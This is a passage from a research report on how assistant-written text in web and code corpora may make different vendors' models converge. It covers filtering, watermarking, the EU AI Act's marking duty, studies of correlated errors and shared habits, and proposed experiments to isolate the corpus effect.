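Vendors that filter out AI text with similar detectors will miss similar text. Visokay and colleagues compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector from the same developer. The commercial detector missed 36% of the AI texts that Open Pangram missed, but only 4% of those that Open Pangram caught. Filtering could therefore leave every vendor with much the same remaining errors. For code, a vendor can discard commits marked as an agent's work, but completions and unmarked agent work would remain.

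Vendors can also run tests on collected code without cooperation, but they can't count on human reviewers to have caught the faults that tests miss. In Russo's data, 58% of the merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes of being opened, and only 40% of all agent pull requests received a review or comment from anyone other than their author. In Amplifying's sample of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026, 44% had a human reviewer. These figures suggest that c, the fraction of the assistants' deviation that checks remove before publication, may be small for faults that tests don't catch.

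Finally, a vendor can pay for new human work, but it then has to make sure that people write it themselves. If nearly nine in ten astronomers now use a model for their papers, many paid programmers will probably use an assistant unless the vendor supervises them. If the vendor publishes the work, its rivals benefit too, which is the common-resource problem again.

### Marking output so that rivals can recognize it

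A vendor that marks its assistant's output mainly helps others filter that output from their training data. A signature in a commit is easy to read but disappears when someone copies the code into another file. A statistical watermark is part of the text itself. When several next words are about equally good, the assistant uses a secret key to favor some of them, and anyone with the key can later test whether a long passage contains more favored words than chance would produce. The watermark is harder to detect in short completions, which offer few such choices, and in code, which offers fewer than prose because much of its wording is fixed. Heavy editing also weakens the signal. Rivals can use the watermark only if the vendor shares the key or provides a detection service.

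Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The duty took effect in August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied, and some uses of a writing or coding assistant may qualify. The law also doesn't ensure that a mark survives when a user pastes the output into a repository or web page. It makes filtering easier for rivals that train on public data, but they still have to look for the marks and decide what to do with marked text.

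### From documents to training data

Read cautiously, these measurements suggest that assistants had written between 5% and 30% of the text on English web pages by mid-2026. The low end is based on Pew's 10% of pages and the assumption that AI wrote half the text on them. The high end is based on Visokay and colleagues' 33% and the assumption that AI wrote nearly all of it. For code newly added to public repositories, a reasonable range is 10% to 50%. The low end allows for the larger size of agents' commits, and the high end allows for GitHub's figure of over 40% plus unmarked completions. These ranges are judgments, not statistical intervals. Assistants' share of all public code is lower because most of the code people wrote before assistants existed is still there.

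If training sets had the same composition, the averaging model would give a multiplier of 0.05 to 0.4 for English web text. For a vendor that trained only on new code, the multiplier would be 0.1 to 1. If all assistants shared an error of two comment lines, that error would then shift the training data by at most two lines.

But training sets don't have the same composition as the web. Suppose a vendor's mix is half web text, 30% code and 20% older books and papers. AI text is on 24% of the web pages and makes up half the words on them, and assistants wrote 10% of the code. Assistant output is then 9% of the mix. If the vendor favors well-linked sites, where half as many pages contain AI text, that share falls to 6%. If the vendor instead adds its own generated data until it is a fifth of the total, models wrote 27% of the mix, but only 7% of the mix is AI text from the shared corpus.

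The growth factor (the spectral radius) depends on how strongly models and people respond to changes in style, as well as on the share of the corpus that assistants write. In the two-vendor copying example, it equals the total assistant-written share because each new model copies the corpus average exactly and people never change how they write. Suppose assistants write 30% of new code but each new model moves only half as far as its training data, because a fixed later stage of training pulls it toward a house style. The growth factor is then 0.15 rather than 0.3. If models copy exactly and people pick up a fifth of any change in the assistants' style, the same 30% share gives a growth factor of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44.

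The share can also depend on which models vendors release. In the critical packages, commits that named Claude Code as co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 753 in February and 2,037 in March 2026. Anthropic had released two new models in February, and other tools' co-author marks rose far less. The timing suggests that better models led developers to use the agent more, though a change in which developers credited it in their commits could have contributed. To measure sensitivity, researchers would have to track a particular habit through such a release and compare how much it changed in the model with how much it changed in newly published code.

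## Whether different vendors' models are growing alike, and why

If vendors' models learn from each other through the shared corpus, retraining should make them more alike. Models from different vendors already give similar answers and make many of the same mistakes. The evidence that they are becoming more alike is weaker, and the shared corpus is one of several possible causes.

### How alike the models are

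Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from seven vendors. In one test, the subjects listed unusual uses for common objects such as a fork. The researchers measured how far apart the lists were in meaning, where 0 means no difference. The average distance was 0.46 between two models and 0.74 between two people. Individually, the models' answers were still about as original as people's. The models' answers were also more alike than people's on the other two tests.

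Format explains part of the gap. When the researchers compared only one-word answers, the distances were 0.71 and 0.85. Switching vendors added almost no variety. Five Llama models, all from Meta, were on average 0.441 apart, compared with 0.445 for models from different vendors.

Measures of similarity between models' answers need a fair baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a 2025 paper that had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. It used a stricter baseline: pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also passed the 2025 paper's similarity threshold. The 2025 paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains even against the stricter baseline.

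*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models by counting exact matches between their answers. Parikh asked 105 models 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each and accepted only one-word answers. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named. When the models could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In the 20 categories where Parikh also had data on people's first answers, the most common answer averaged 69% of responses among models and 36% among people, though the people were US students from around 2004.

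### Mistakes in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

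More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different vendors. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' regression predicts 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this pattern, because when the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error.

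Asking several models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

In the averaging model, the correlation r sets a floor that adding vendors cannot lower, and other researchers have measured r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better, *Hidden Clones* (2026) questions about images, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) rough numerical estimates. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The last column of the table applies each correlation to the earlier example in which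 one vendor alone would typically shift the training data by 8 comment lines.

| Task | Correlation between different vendors' or families' models | Lowest typical drift with any number of vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers | 0.42 | 5.2 lines |
| Questions about images | 0.53 | 5.8 lines |
| Numerical estimates | 0.59 | 6.2 lines |
| Forecasts | 0.77 | 7.0 lines |

The forecasting correlation probably overstates shared bias, because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. The image correlation is based only on whether each answer was right, so hard questions raise it even if the models make different mistakes. None of the tasks measures coding habits, for which the correlation could be higher or lower.

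The correlation also depends on which models are pooled. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models from different vendors were about as correlated (0.42) as those of two Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. A market with several similar leading assistants may therefore average out errors less well than one that also includes quite different models.

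### Whether the likeness is growing

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared 68 models from 12 vendors, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They grouped the models by release date and measured the distance between answers from different vendors' models within each group. On the test of unusual uses for objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 open-ended requests from real users, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines persisted in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis with different models representing each vendor.

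The larger decline is harder to interpret, because the researchers treated each list of uses as one text and didn't control for length. In Wenger and Kenett's experiment, a prompt that produced longer answers also made the models look more alike. If newer models write longer lists, some of the decline could come from the added length.

Parikh's exact-match results are mixed. Within the product lines of six large vendors, later models tended to give more conventional answers, but the trend was weak and statistically insignificant when Parikh compared models of similar size. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen still became more conventional. Claude did too until its fifth generation, when several models moved away from the common answers, and DeepSeek's models went back and forth.

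Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy suggests that errors could become more correlated as models improve, but it comes from comparing models with each other, not from following them over time.

### Package names, libraries and coding style

Coding assistants sometimes tell users to install packages that don't exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. 104 of the invented names came from all five models. These made up under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Shared errors can thus make up a large part of models' mistakes even when most of their distinct errors differ.

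Churilov suggests two causes. Tutorials that every vendor collects may refer to a package by an informal name, or models may apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. Neither cause requires one model to learn from another. Tests should keep most of these errors out of the corpus, but they are less effective if someone registers the invented name, as happened with 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months.

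Models also agree on which real libraries to use. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from six vendors on 525 Python tasks. All eight used NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib more than any other library. The models used NumPy on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. When asked to start a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy at least 99% of the time. They agreed less on deep learning, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose PyTorch, Mistral's model always chose Keras, and most of the others usually chose TensorFlow.

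Public code shows some of the same tendencies. Tamura and Tsugawa (2026), in *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality*, examined how programmers name functions and variables in about 1.1 million GitHub repositories in six languages. Naming styles were less varied in recently created repositories, and variety fell markedly around 2023 and 2024 in several languages. *code_transformed* (2025) reports a decline in single-letter variable names and names ending in digits, both of which most models avoid. The timing fits the spread of assistants, but automatic formatting tools or changes in the kinds of projects people publish could have contributed.

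*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no such convergence among versions of 50 long-lived projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. Functions became less similar in the Java projects and showed no significant change in the Python ones. Both results can be true because Marchezan and colleagues looked for similar functions within established projects, where much of the code is old, while Tamura and Tsugawa compared names across new repositories. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) concludes that assistants appear to standardize coding style while programmers' overall approaches stay diverse.

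Evidence about people's own habits is even less direct. The rise of "delve" in academic abstracts shows that assistants change published prose, but it doesn't show whether they change how people write unaided. Spiro looked for an effect on human judgment in 179 forecasting questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The human forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, but movement toward the correct answer explained the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

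### Models that name a rival

In December 2023, Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a user's request on the grounds that it would violate OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI explained that the web was full of ChatGPT output and that xAI had accidentally included some in Grok's training data. He added that the problem was rare and that xAI had used no OpenAI code to make Grok.

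A year later, users found that DeepSeek's V3 model often identified itself as ChatGPT. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' output, but didn't publish the evidence. DeepSeek wrote in material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model that V3's base model had learned from ordinary web pages and e-books. It said that some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it hadn't included those answers intentionally.

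If the developers' accounts are right, text from one vendor's assistant reached another vendor's model through the public web. The cases don't show how much else the model picked up from that text. An assistant's name is also unusual, because early web text about AI assistants mentioned ChatGPT far more often than its rivals, and a new model has little other text to learn its own name from.

### Five explanations

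The table gives an observation that would help to separate each explanation from the others.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Overlapping human data | Models trained only on text from before 2022 are just as alike |
| Similar post-training | Likeness changes with the post-training method while the base model stays the same |
| Deliberate training on a rival's output | A model picks up arbitrary habits that its rival shows only in private answers |
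| Common benchmarks | Models are more alike on tasks that benchmarks cover than on similar tasks that they leave out |
| Shared corpus | Models with later data cut-off dates are more alike under the same post-training, but not if developers remove assistant text from the data |

There is good evidence that overlapping human data is one cause of the likeness. Spiro found that the models' forecasting errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, though five topics are very few. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for similarities among base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been post-trained into assistants. Given an opening in the style of a helpful assistant, base Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors for time, while base OLMo 3 and Qwen3 mostly compared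 it to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies preferences that the base model already has. When they added one metaphor about time, language or another topic to the post-training data, the model readily adopted it if the base model already favored it. A single example comparing the topic to food had no effect. But these base models were trained on web text collected after ChatGPT's release, so the experiment can't show whether the preferences came from human writing or from earlier assistants' output.

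Post-training affects how alike the finished models are. Parikh tested OLMo 3.1, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. The base model gave the most common answer 23% of the time. After the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns from example conversations, the figure was 54%, and later stages changed it little. Part of the increase came from learning to answer questions at all. Two DeepSeek models with the same original base also differed widely. On average, the other models were only about a third as likely to give the newer model's answers as the older one's. A vendor can therefore make its model more or less conventional without changing what the base model learned from the corpus.

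Shared benchmarks explain these results less well, since no major benchmark rewards a model for saying "oak". The leaderboard study likewise found that vendors' overall performance converged but their mix of strengths did not. Benchmarks could still encourage a shared style if the people who rate answers prefer it.

Deliberate copying should make a model resemble one rival much more than the others. In Churilov's data, DeepSeek V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini overlapped most in the package names they invented, with 344 in common out of 1,005. The average overlap between two models was 22%. Churilov draws no conclusion about whether either learned from the other. After allowing for how often each model gives rare answers, Parikh found no pair among 5,460 that shared unusually many of them. Each pair had too few such answers for the test to rule out copying.

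The shared corpus can't explain most of the similarity that Wenger and Kenett found, because their models dated from 2024 or earlier, when the web still held little AI text. The corpus should have a greater effect on recent models, but the evidence that those models are growing more alike is mixed, and vendors have also changed their post-training. The corpus may have added to a similarity that other causes created. Even a modest addition could matter, because Hodel and West found that a pool of more varied models holds up better under repeated retraining.

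### Isolating the shared corpus

Researchers could isolate the effect of the corpus by training otherwise identical models on web crawls from 2021 and 2026, matched for size and subject, and giving them all the same post-training. They would train a third set of models on the 2026 crawl after using a detector to remove assistant text, and a fourth on the 2021 crawl with assistant text added. If assistant text in the corpus makes models more alike, models trained on the 2026 crawl should be more alike than those trained on the 2021 crawl. Removing assistant text should make models less alike, and adding it should make them more alike. The third set is necessary because software libraries and topics also changed between 2021 and 2026.

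The effect could be small but measurable. Suppose people use library A for 60% of download calls, assistants use it for 90%, and assistants wrote a tenth of the newer code. Library A's share of the newer code then rises from 60% to 63%. With 10,000 test prompts per model, the sampling error in the difference between two models is about 0.7 percentage points, so the test could detect a 3-point shift. Researchers would also have to train each model several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

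A second design tests whether one vendor's public code influences a rival's model. Researchers could list 1,000 pairs of equally good choices, such as two names for the same kind of variable, and toss a coin to pick one from each pair. They would then have the vendor's assistant write useful public code that always follows the coin tosses, but never mark its answers to users this way. Later, they would test a rival's new model. Without any transfer, it should favor the chosen option in about 50% of pairs, give or take 1.6 points. A result of 55% would be strong evidence that the public code had influenced it.

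Human data, post-training and benchmarks couldn't produce this result, because they have no connection to the coin tosses. Training on the assistant's private answers couldn't produce it either, since the marks appear only in public code. The researchers' main difficulty would be publishing enough code to affect a very large training set, and the rival's filters might remove it.

Researchers have carried out parts of both designs. The FineWeb team's comparison of web crawls measured benchmark scores, not likeness to other vendors' assistants. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned one model on another's watermarked output and looked for traces of the watermark in the new model. With full access to that model, they could detect the traces with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.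 They supplied the watermarked text directly, so it didn't have to pass through publication, crawling and a rival's filters. Patel and colleagues, Parikh and Churilov tested finished models from many vendors, but those models differed in both training data and post-training, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of the training data.
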